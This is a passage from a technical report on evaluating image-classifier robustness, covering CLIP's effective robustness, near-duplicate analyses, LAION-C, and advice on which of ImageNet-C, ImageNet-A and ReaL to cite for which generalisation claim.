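The underlying network was frozen, and its average accuracy under the shifts hardly changed, so its effective robustness fell mainly because its expected score rose. Some of the 9.2-point gain probably came from learning the quirks of ImageNet's labels. If so, zero-shot CLIP's ImageNet accuracy understates how well it recognises ordinary objects, and the baseline sets its expected score too low. But this can't explain all of CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-A. With the probe, CLIP scores about two points higher than ConvNeXt-Base on ImageNet and 41 points higher on ImageNet-A.

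Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found that changing the ordinary test can reverse which models look more robust. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million pictures with captions, and tested them all on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models looked more robust when the ordinary test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when it was held-out YFCC pictures. A model tends to do worse on an ordinary test that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its expected score under the shift and makes its actual score look better by comparison.

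Their solution is to predict the score from both ordinary accuracies, x and y:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b)

Expit turns a logit back into an accuracy, and the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from fitting the formula to many models. Shi and colleagues also applied it to models trained on ImageNet, on pictures from LAION (a public collection of web pictures with captions), or on both. These are averages over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings:

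| Training data | Effective robustness, ImageNet baseline (points) | Effective robustness, both baselines (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet and LAION | +3.32 | +0.16 |

On ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone explained only 22% of the variation between models, while the two accuracies together explained 98%. The correction was less complete for larger LAION models that Shi and colleagues downloaded instead of training themselves. After the correction, these models still had 7.5 of their original 39.8 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R.

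Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust in this sense than standard classifiers, but the CLIP models are still more accurate on drawings and renditions. A test made of LAION pictures presumably contains some drawings too, so controlling for accuracy on it may remove the benefit of varied training data. Whether this benefit counts as robustness depends partly on how robustness is defined.

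The result also leaves the question open for ImageNet-A, which Shi and colleagues left out because its filter makes it behave differently. Researchers also can't apply their method directly to models with private training data, such as OpenAI's CLIP.

### Did CLIP learn from pictures like those in ImageNet-A?

CLIP's advantage seems to come from its training pictures rather than from learning with text. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP-style models with text and ordinary classifiers without it, using the same ImageNet pictures. On most natural shifts, both kinds of model followed the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports that CLIP models trained on several large web collections were robust, while those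 trained on captioned ImageNet pictures were not.

The choice of web pictures used for training matters too. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, list two CLIP models with the same network and about 400 million training pictures each. One was trained on OpenAI's collection and the other on LAION-400M. Their ImageNet accuracies are almost equal, at 63.38% and 62.94%, but they score 31.44% and 21.64% on ImageNet-A.

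One worry is that the web collections contain the test pictures themselves. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for duplicates of pictures from 35 test sets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed a model's overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted near-duplicates in ImageNet's own training set as well:

| Test set | Pictures | With a near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set | With a near-duplicate in LAION-400M |
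|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |

Five pictures can change an ImageNet-A score by at most 0.07 points, so copies can't explain a good score there. The first row is more of a concern, because ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ReaL both reuse the validation pictures. Suppose a model would normally get 80% of the near-duplicates right but gets them all right because it has seen copies. Its accuracy would rise by about 0.5 points, which is small but larger than the gap between the four best models on ReaL in the DINOv3 comparison. But all four had a probe trained on ImageNet, so they had similar access to the copies.

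A training picture can also help without being a copy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the similarity s between two pictures by comparing a CLIP model's internal representations of them. For each test picture t, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION picture that was closer to t. In symbols, they removed x if

s(t, x) > max over ImageNet training pictures z of s(t, z)

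They then trained new CLIP models from scratch. They started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near-identical pictures, and added ImageNet's training pictures.

| Removed from the training data | Pictures removed | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 68.66 | 23.33 | 72.90 | 50.21 |
| Pictures close to ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 68.85 | 22.99 | 72.44 | 50.25 |
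| Pictures close to ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 68.71 | 23.44 | 69.48 | 46.92 |
| Pictures close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 68.34 | 22.70 | 69.35 | 44.78 |
| Pictures close to any of six test sets | 12,352,759 | 68.05 | 22.15 | 67.88 | 44.12 |

Accuracy on ImageNet-A fell by 0.34 points, or about 26 pictures, which is well within sampling error. Accuracy on drawings and renditions fell more clearly, but the models kept most of their advantage. If it followed the trend for ImageNet-trained models, a model with 68% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The model trained without close matches to those sketches scored 44.78%.

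This is good evidence that CLIP's results don't depend on a few very close matches, but weaker evidence against familiarity in a broader sense. For ImageNet-A, the reduced LAION set still had 1.1 million pictures just below the cut-off, eight times as many as ImageNet had. CLIP was also much more accurate on test pictures that resembled something in its training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues explain that they couldn't go further because ImageNet-A's pictures don't share a style or subject. One can at least try to remove all sketches from a collection, but it isn't clear what removing everything like ImageNet-A would mean.

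Radford and colleagues looked at the opposite case, in which CLIP's training data contained almost nothing like the test. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, zero-shot CLIP scored 88.4%, while a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels scored 92.5%. They took this as a sign that CLIP hasn't solved the underlying problem of generalisation. But a linear probe on CLIP's outputs scored 99.2%, so the network could distinguish the digits, and the failure was in matching them to their names.

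### LAION-C and the familiarity of ImageNet-C

A model may score higher on ImageNet-C because its training data included pictures with similar corruptions, whatever those pictures show. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage.

They then designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

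- *Mosaic* rebuilds a picture from tiles of other photographs with similar colours.
- *Glitched* shifts parts of the picture sideways and displaces its colour channels.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the picture as short strokes.
- *Geometric shapes* covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- *Stickers* covers it with small patches of other photographs.
- *Luminance checkerboard* makes alternate squares lighter and darker.

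Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet validation pictures. To make the task manageable for people, they merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 groups, such as dogs, boats and fruit. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who each classified 600 distorted pictures. These are some of the results:

| | ImageNet (%) | LAION-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 89.8 | 67.5 |
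| EVA-02-L | 90.1 | 66.8 |
| ViT-H, CLIP training on LAION | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| BEiT-v2-L | 87.4 | 47.7 |
| ViT-B/16, AugReg | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP training on LAION | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 81.2 | 19.9 |
| Best person | – | 55.2 |
| Average person | – | 47.0 |

The best models beat the best person overall, but people did slightly better on mosaics and glitched pictures. Models did much better when shapes or stickers covered the object. Li and colleagues suspect that some models relied on the visible background in those cases, so a right answer doesn't always mean that the model recognised the object.

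### Do high ImageNet-C scores come from exposure?

Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C no longer represents a distribution shift for models trained on web data, so a high score may reflect exposure to similar images in training rather than robustness. They support this with the search and two other kinds of evidence.

The first is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C. (They calculated it with a CLIP network, so these numbers aren't comparable with ImageNet-A's 50.40.) The difference shows that LAION-C is further from typical web pictures than ImageNet-C is. But FID compares whole collections, so it can miss rare corruptions, and Mintun and colleagues found that a few training examples of a corruption can be enough for a network to handle it. If one picture in a thousand were blurred, LAION-400M would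 contain 400,000 blurred pictures, but they would hardly affect the FID.

The second is difficulty. The models did much better on ImageNet-C than on LAION-C, even when both used the same 16 groups. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models may find a test easy either because it is familiar or because they generalise well. There are also reasons other than novelty for LAION-C to be harder. Li and colleagues set the distortion strengths so that either people or a ViT-B would do no better than chance at the highest level. At that level, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object.

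LAION-C is much harder than ImageNet-C even for networks that had no web-scale training to prepare them for ImageNet-C. In tests by Benz and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k classified 39.2% of ImageNet-C images correctly, choosing among 1,000 classes. The ResNet-50 in the table above, also trained on ImageNet-1k, classified 19.9% of LAION-C images correctly, choosing among only 16.

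Other results also suggest that exposure isn't the main reason for high scores. Hesse and colleagues found that image-text models had no clear advantage on ImageNet-C over label-trained models with the same image networks, though they should have one if seeing damaged pictures on the web were enough. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that zero-shot CLIP improved on standard models under natural shifts but generally not on the paper's other tests.

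ImageNet-C scores also predict LAION-C scores fairly well. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, about five in six pairs of models ranked in the same order on both tests (Kendall's tau = 0.66). We wouldn't expect this much agreement if high ImageNet-C scores came only from familiarity with its corruptions.

Ordinary accuracy could produce much of this agreement, however. Li and colleagues list full results for 16 vision models, and the rank correlation between their ImageNet and LAION-C scores is 0.96, so accuracy on undistorted pictures largely predicts a model's rank on LAION-C. The two ViT-B models are an exception. They are equally accurate on ImageNet, but the one with CLIP training on LAION is nearly 11 points worse on LAION-C. They also differ in patch size and picture size, so the training data may not be the reason.

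A distortion that is rare on the web can still resemble something in a model's training. BEiT-v2 learns by filling in hidden patches of pictures, which is a little like recognising an object partly covered by stickers. It scored 43.8% on stickers, compared with 24.6% for the ViT-H trained on LAION, although the ViT-H did better on LAION-C as a whole. BEiT-v2 scored only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

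Deliberate exposure can have a large effect. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with LAION-C's distortions, and its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%. Most of its earlier mistakes therefore came from unfamiliarity, not missing information. Repeating the experiment with ImageNet-C's corruptions would test their argument better than difficulty does, because a model that had already learned these corruptions from the web should gain little from more examples. A more direct test would follow Mayilvahanan and colleagues by removing blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures from a web collection, training a new model on the rest, and measuring how much its mCE rises.

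## Which test should a writer cite for which claim about generalisation?

A writer should cite a test that varies what the claim is about. ImageNet-C supports claims about degraded pictures, ImageNet-A supports claims about scenes that earlier networks misclassified, and ReaL supports claims about labels. None of them alone supports the claim that a model "generalises better".

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* puts the general rule in symbols. A set of scores M supports an inference I only when combined with some assumptions A:

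M ∧ A → I

Broader claims need more assumptions, and each assumption needs evidence. If a model has a good ImageNet-C score, we need only ordinary statistical assumptions to infer that it would do about as well on more pictures corrupted by the same algorithms. To infer that it will cope with a dirty camera lens, we must also assume that the simulated corruption resembles the real one.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

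| Claim | Evidence to cite | What the evidence does not show |
|---|---|---|
| The model tolerates degraded images | ImageNet-C, with a result for each corruption | That it tolerates real fog, unfamiliar distortions or an attacker |
| The model handles unusual scenes that defeated earlier networks | ImageNet-A, plus a natural test built without adversarial filtering, such as ObjectNet | How often it will fail in ordinary use |
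| The gain is not fitted to faulty labels | ReaL accuracy beside accuracy on the original labels | That the model will do well on new pictures |
| The model generalises better, without qualification | Agreement across corruptions, new photographs, unusual scenes and artistic renditions, with checked labels | That the advantage extends to shifts nobody has tested |

The first claim needs a result for each corruption because average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on one corruption falls. The noise training that Yin and colleagues tested raised average accuracy on corrupted pictures by 6.5 points but lowered accuracy on pictures with the fog corruption by almost 10 points.

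For the second claim, a writer should cite another test alongside ImageNet-A, because two tests can rank the same models differently. In the comparison by Siméoni and colleagues, DINOv2 beats Web-DINO on ImageNet-A by 81.7% to 71.6%, but Web-DINO beats DINOv2 on ObjectNet by 69.7% to 66.4%. Both gaps are too large to be due to chance. Subject matter may partly explain the reversal. Many of ImageNet-A's photographs come from iNaturalist, and DINOv2 is much better at naming species (86.1% against 74.1% on the iNaturalist 2021 test), whereas ObjectNet shows household objects. Scoring ImageNet-A's animals and objects separately would test this guess.

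For the third claim, ReImageNet is now probably a better second set of labels than ReaL, if the writer has each model's saved predictions. ReaL remains useful for comparisons with older papers. Volkov and colleagues warn that a cleaner benchmark may make people too confident in results that distribution shift still limits.

The unqualified claim is hard to support, but some comparisons come close to supporting it. The largest DINOv3 model beats DINOv2 on the original labels and on all seven other ImageNet tests in the comparison. Its smallest lead is 0.5 points, on ReaL, which is just outside the margin for chance. The results for the smallest versions of the two models are mixed. DINOv3 leads on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, but DINOv2 is 0.3 points ahead on ReaL, which could be chance. The claim should therefore specify which versions it covers. Taori and colleagues add that even a model that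 handled every shift in their study could fail under others.

### How the DINOv3 paper groups its tests

Siméoni and colleagues explain what they use each test for, which makes their claims easier to check. They use ImageNetV2 and ReaL to look for overfitting to the ImageNet validation set. They describe ImageNet-A and ObjectNet as deliberately difficult examples, and use ImageNet-C to measure robustness to corruptions. But their results table groups ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet under the heading "Hard", which could suggest that all three measure the same quality.

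ImageNetV2 and ReaL also detect different kinds of overfitting. ImageNetV2 has new pictures, so it can expose a model that happens to suit the 50,000 validation pictures. But its labels come from much the same procedure as the original labels, so a model that has learned to predict ImageNet's search terms may keep its advantage. ReaL can expose this second kind of overfitting, but it reuses the validation pictures. Siméoni and colleagues chose each probe's settings by its accuracy on those pictures, so ReaL can't independently check that choice. The effect of this selection is probably small, since they compared only 30 combinations of settings per model.

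Siméoni and colleagues call DINOv3's and PEcore's results virtually the same on both ImageNetV2 and ReaL, but the two tests support different conclusions. On the original labels, PEcore leads by 0.9 points. At the rate Beyer and colleagues found for strong models in 2020, that lead should shrink to about 0.5 points on ReaL. Instead, the models tie, which is modest evidence that part of PEcore's lead came from predicting the original labels. On ImageNetV2, PEcore leads by 0.2 points. That test has only 10,000 pictures, so chance can move the difference by about a point, and the result is compatible with both no gap and the original 0.9-point gap.

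For the smaller DINOv3 models, Siméoni and colleagues published ReaL accuracy in place of ordinary accuracy, along with results on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Their comparison of these models includes neither ImageNet-A nor ImageNet-C. Berreby, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CanViT*, a paper on a model that examines a scene in successive glimpses, pointed out the missing accuracy and trained new linear probes to supply it:

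| DINOv3 model | ReaL, as published (%) | ReaL, new probe (%) | Original labels, new probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 87.0 | 87.08 | 81.40 |
| ViT-S+ | 88.0 | 88.08 | 82.89 |
| ViT-B | 89.3 | 89.54 | 85.00 |
| ViT-L | 90.2 | 90.42 | 87.44 |
| ViT-H+ | 90.3 | 90.31 | 87.65 |

The last column lets readers compare ReaL with the original labels. From ViT-B to ViT-L, errors fell by 16% on the original labels but by only 8% on ReaL. The larger model may be better at guessing which valid label ImageNet uses, or errors in the ReaL labels may be hiding some of its improvement. Without the last column, a reader could also mistake ViT-B's ReaL score of 89.3% for ordinary accuracy and overrate the model by more than four points.

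Berreby and colleagues disclose that they chose their probes' settings to maximise ReaL accuracy. Their ReaL scores may therefore be slightly too high, and other settings might have given better accuracy on the original labels.

### When none of the three fits

ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ReaL all test whether a model can name an object from ImageNet's classes in a single picture. Some claims need a different test:

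- ImageNetV2 is the natural choice for the claim that a model does well on new pictures of the same kind. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNetV2 and the original pictures.
- ObjectNet suits claims about unusual poses and settings. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-R suits claims about recognising objects in paintings, toys and other renditions.

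These tests have labelling errors too. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 4.4% of labels are wrong in ImageNetV2, 2.3% in ObjectNet and 1.5% in ImageNet-R. These estimates rest on the same doubtful assumption as their figure for ImageNet-A, but they are a reason not to give much weight to small gaps between the best models.

ReImageNet's extra annotations can support some narrower claims. For example, its annotators marked objects that can be identified only by reading text in the picture. On 284 such pictures, SigLIP2 is right 96.5% of the time and EfficientNetV2 82.0%, although they score almost the same on all pictures with a single label (89.1% and 88.8%). Someone choosing a model to recognise packaged goods would learn more from those 284 pictures than from an mCE.

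The best evidence usually comes from testing models on the intended task. Suppose a conservation group wants to identify wild plants and animals. SigLIP 2 has the highest ReaL accuracy of the nine models in the DINOv3 comparison, 0.6 points above DINOv2. But with probes trained on iNaturalist 2021, DINOv2 scores 86.1% and SigLIP 2 scores 82.7%. DINOv3 does best, at 89.8%.

An average score on the right task can still hide failures for some users. When Siméoni and colleagues break down one set of results by region, the largest DINOv3 model scores 90.7 for Europe and 76.7 for Africa. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats the step from a score to a decision as a separate inference, and requires the decision rule to reflect what the user values, treat subgroups fairly and have no harmful wider effects.

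A test set drawn from the intended use can be small. With 400 randomly chosen photographs and an accuracy of about 80%, the 95% margin of error is four percentage points either way. That is too wide to separate two similar models, but the test would still reveal a serious failure. Random choice matters because a folder of photographs that happened to be available may leave out the difficult cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, cites a review in which 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on such convenience samples.

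### What to report with a score

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 items of advice from 52 studies and found broad agreement that reporting is a weak point of AI evaluation. Templates can help, but describing a dataset doesn't explain a particular score. For example, *Eval Factsheets* (2025) offers a standard form and fills one in for ImageNet. The form lists a test set of 100,000 images with secret labels and gives human top-five accuracy, while most published ImageNet scores count only a model's top answer on the 50,000 validation images.

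For the three tests in this report, a reader needs the following:

- Ordinary accuracy and a matched baseline. The best comparison is a model with the same ordinary accuracy. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on larger shares of ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose, but only as much as ordinary accuracy predicted. For ImageNet-A, the baseline should use ordinary pictures of the same 200 classes.
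- Training data and augmentations. This includes any search for copies of the test pictures, and any augmentation that resembles a test corruption.
- Resolution and cropping. The choice can reverse a result. A small ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet labels beats its DINOv3 counterpart on ReaL by 87.3% to 86.6% when pictures are 256 pixels wide, but loses by 83.0% to 87.7% at 512 pixels.
- The exact ImageNet-C score. "ImageNet-C: 45" could be an mCE or an average accuracy. The writer should also say whether the pictures came from the official files or from corruptions generated in memory.
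- The class restriction on ImageNet-A. The writer should say whether the model chose among 200 classes or all 1,000.
- Uncertainty. If possible, this should come from a paired comparison on the same pictures, and from several training runs if the claim is about a training method.
- Model selection. If researchers used a test to choose settings, a checkpoint or a model, they should say so, because its score is no longer independent of their choices.

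### Choosing the test before seeing the scores

Choosing the most favourable test afterwards can make a useless change look helpful. Suppose that a new training method has no effect and that each of k independent tests has a probability α of showing a convincing gain by chance. The probability of at least one such gain is:

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

If a model is no better than its baseline and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one of three independent tests shows a significant gain is 14%. If a researcher can choose among ImageNet-C's 15 separate corruptions, ImageNet-A and ReaL, the chance rises to 58%. Real test scores are correlated, so the true figures are lower, but the chosen result will still tend to exaggerate the gain.

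Choosing which test to cite after seeing the scores also misleads readers when the differences between models are real. In the DINOv3 comparison, a different model comes first on each of the three tests. Each model's developers could truthfully claim the best result on a recognised test of generalisation, and a reader who saw only one of these claims would not know that other models scored higher on the other two tests.

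It is better to name the tests, the exact scores and the comparison models beforehand, and then report every result. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that before authors treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability, they state what a score is meant to show, which population it covers, how they ran the test and what decision it will inform.

Researchers may still need to revise a claim after seeing the results. The procedure in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* starts by defining the intended inference and ends by constraining it to fit the evidence. Someone who set out to show robustness to all corruptions can narrow the claim to noise and blur if the method fails on fog, as long as the paper still reports the fog result. They can also report tests they thought of later, if they label them as later additions.

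Naming tests beforehand doesn't fully prevent selective reporting, because the test sets are public and it is well known how methods tend to score on them. A researcher with a new augmentation method can expect it to do well on ImageNet-C and poorly on ImageNet-A, and could name only ImageNet-C. The choice of tests should therefore depend on the claim. If a writer claims robustness "in the real world" but reports no test on unaltered photographs, readers can fairly ask why.

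### Two overbroad sentences, rewritten

The first example comes from an invented abstract:

> Our augmentation method makes image classifiers generalise better to real-world conditions, reducing mCE by 10 points.

Suppose the paper's results section shows that the researchers tested one ResNet-50, that its ordinary accuracy hardly changed, and that most of the gain came from noise and blur. A more accurate version would be:

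> Our augmentation method lowered a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 66.7, with ordinary accuracy almost unchanged (76.1% and 76.3%). Errors fell on all noise and blur corruptions but rose on fog and contrast. Accuracy on ObjectNet did not measurably improve.

The new version replaces "image classifiers" with the one network tested and "real-world conditions" with the simulated ones. The ordinary accuracy shows that the gain does not simply come from a better classifier. Readers can learn from the fog and ObjectNet results when not to use the method, though these results may make it look less impressive.

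The second example uses published scores. Someone might summarise the DINOv3 comparison like this:

> DINOv3 generalises better than SigLIP 2.

The scores support something narrower:

With linear probes trained on ImageNet-1k, DINOv3 had a much lower mCE than SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-C (19.6 against 30.0) and was more accurate on ImageNet-A (86.9% against 84.6%). The two scored about the same on ReaL, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. SigLIP 2 was more accurate on the original labels (89.1% against 88.4%) and on ImageNet-R (92.2% against 91.1%).

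A writer with room for only one sentence could use "DINOv3 tolerates ImageNet-C's corruptions better than SigLIP 2", which is well supported. The sentence shouldn't mention specific corruptions such as fog or blur, because the comparison gives only the average over all 15.

Both rewritten claims compare models and do not predict an error rate in use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* recommends this restriction for ImageNet, because accuracy often falls sharply on a new dataset while the ranking of models stays mostly the same. The ranking is less reliable among models that perform similarly, so the second rewritten claim gives results for each test.

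### Should the three scores be averaged?

A single average of ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ReaL can help someone choose a general-purpose model when they have no particular use in mind. A fixed average also makes it harder to advertise only the favourable result, and it reduces the influence of chance in any one test.

The three scores are hard to average because they have different units and very different ranges. Subtracting mCE from 100 makes higher numbers better but doesn't turn it into an accuracy. Among the nine models in the DINOv3 comparison, ReaL scores span 1.9 points, mCE spans 20.4 and ImageNet-A scores span 32.5. ReaL therefore has almost no effect on the ranking in a plain average.

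One remedy is to rescale each test so that the worst of the nine models gets 0 and the best gets 1. Another is to average the models' ranks. These are the results for the top five models, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Plain average, using 100 − mCE | Rescaled average | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 85.9 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| PEcore | 85.6 | 0.93 | 1.8 |
| DINOv2 | 82.5 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
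| SigLIP 2 | 81.7 | 0.78 | 3.3 |
| AM-RADIO | 81.5 | 0.76 | 4.7 |

All three methods put DINOv3 and PEcore on top, but they each order the next three models differently. DINOv2 is third in the plain average, fifth after rescaling and fourth by average rank. The rescaled average also depends on which other models are in the comparison. If we remove Franca, the weakest model on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, DINOv2 moves ahead of AM-RADIO.

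An average is also least informative when the tests disagree, which is when people would most want to use one, because the winner can then depend on the weights. A model that beats another on all three tests wins under any set of positive weights, so nobody needs an average to compare them. Using equal weights means treating a model's tolerance of noise, its handling of unusual scenes and its agreement with corrected labels as equally important, and few users would value them that way.

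Averaging makes more sense when tests share a unit and have a similar purpose, such as measuring accuracy on several sets of unaltered photographs. For ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ReaL, it is better to publish separate scores and let readers choose weights that suit their use. A paper that includes an average should explain how the scores were scaled and weighted, and say whether another reasonable choice would change the ranking.
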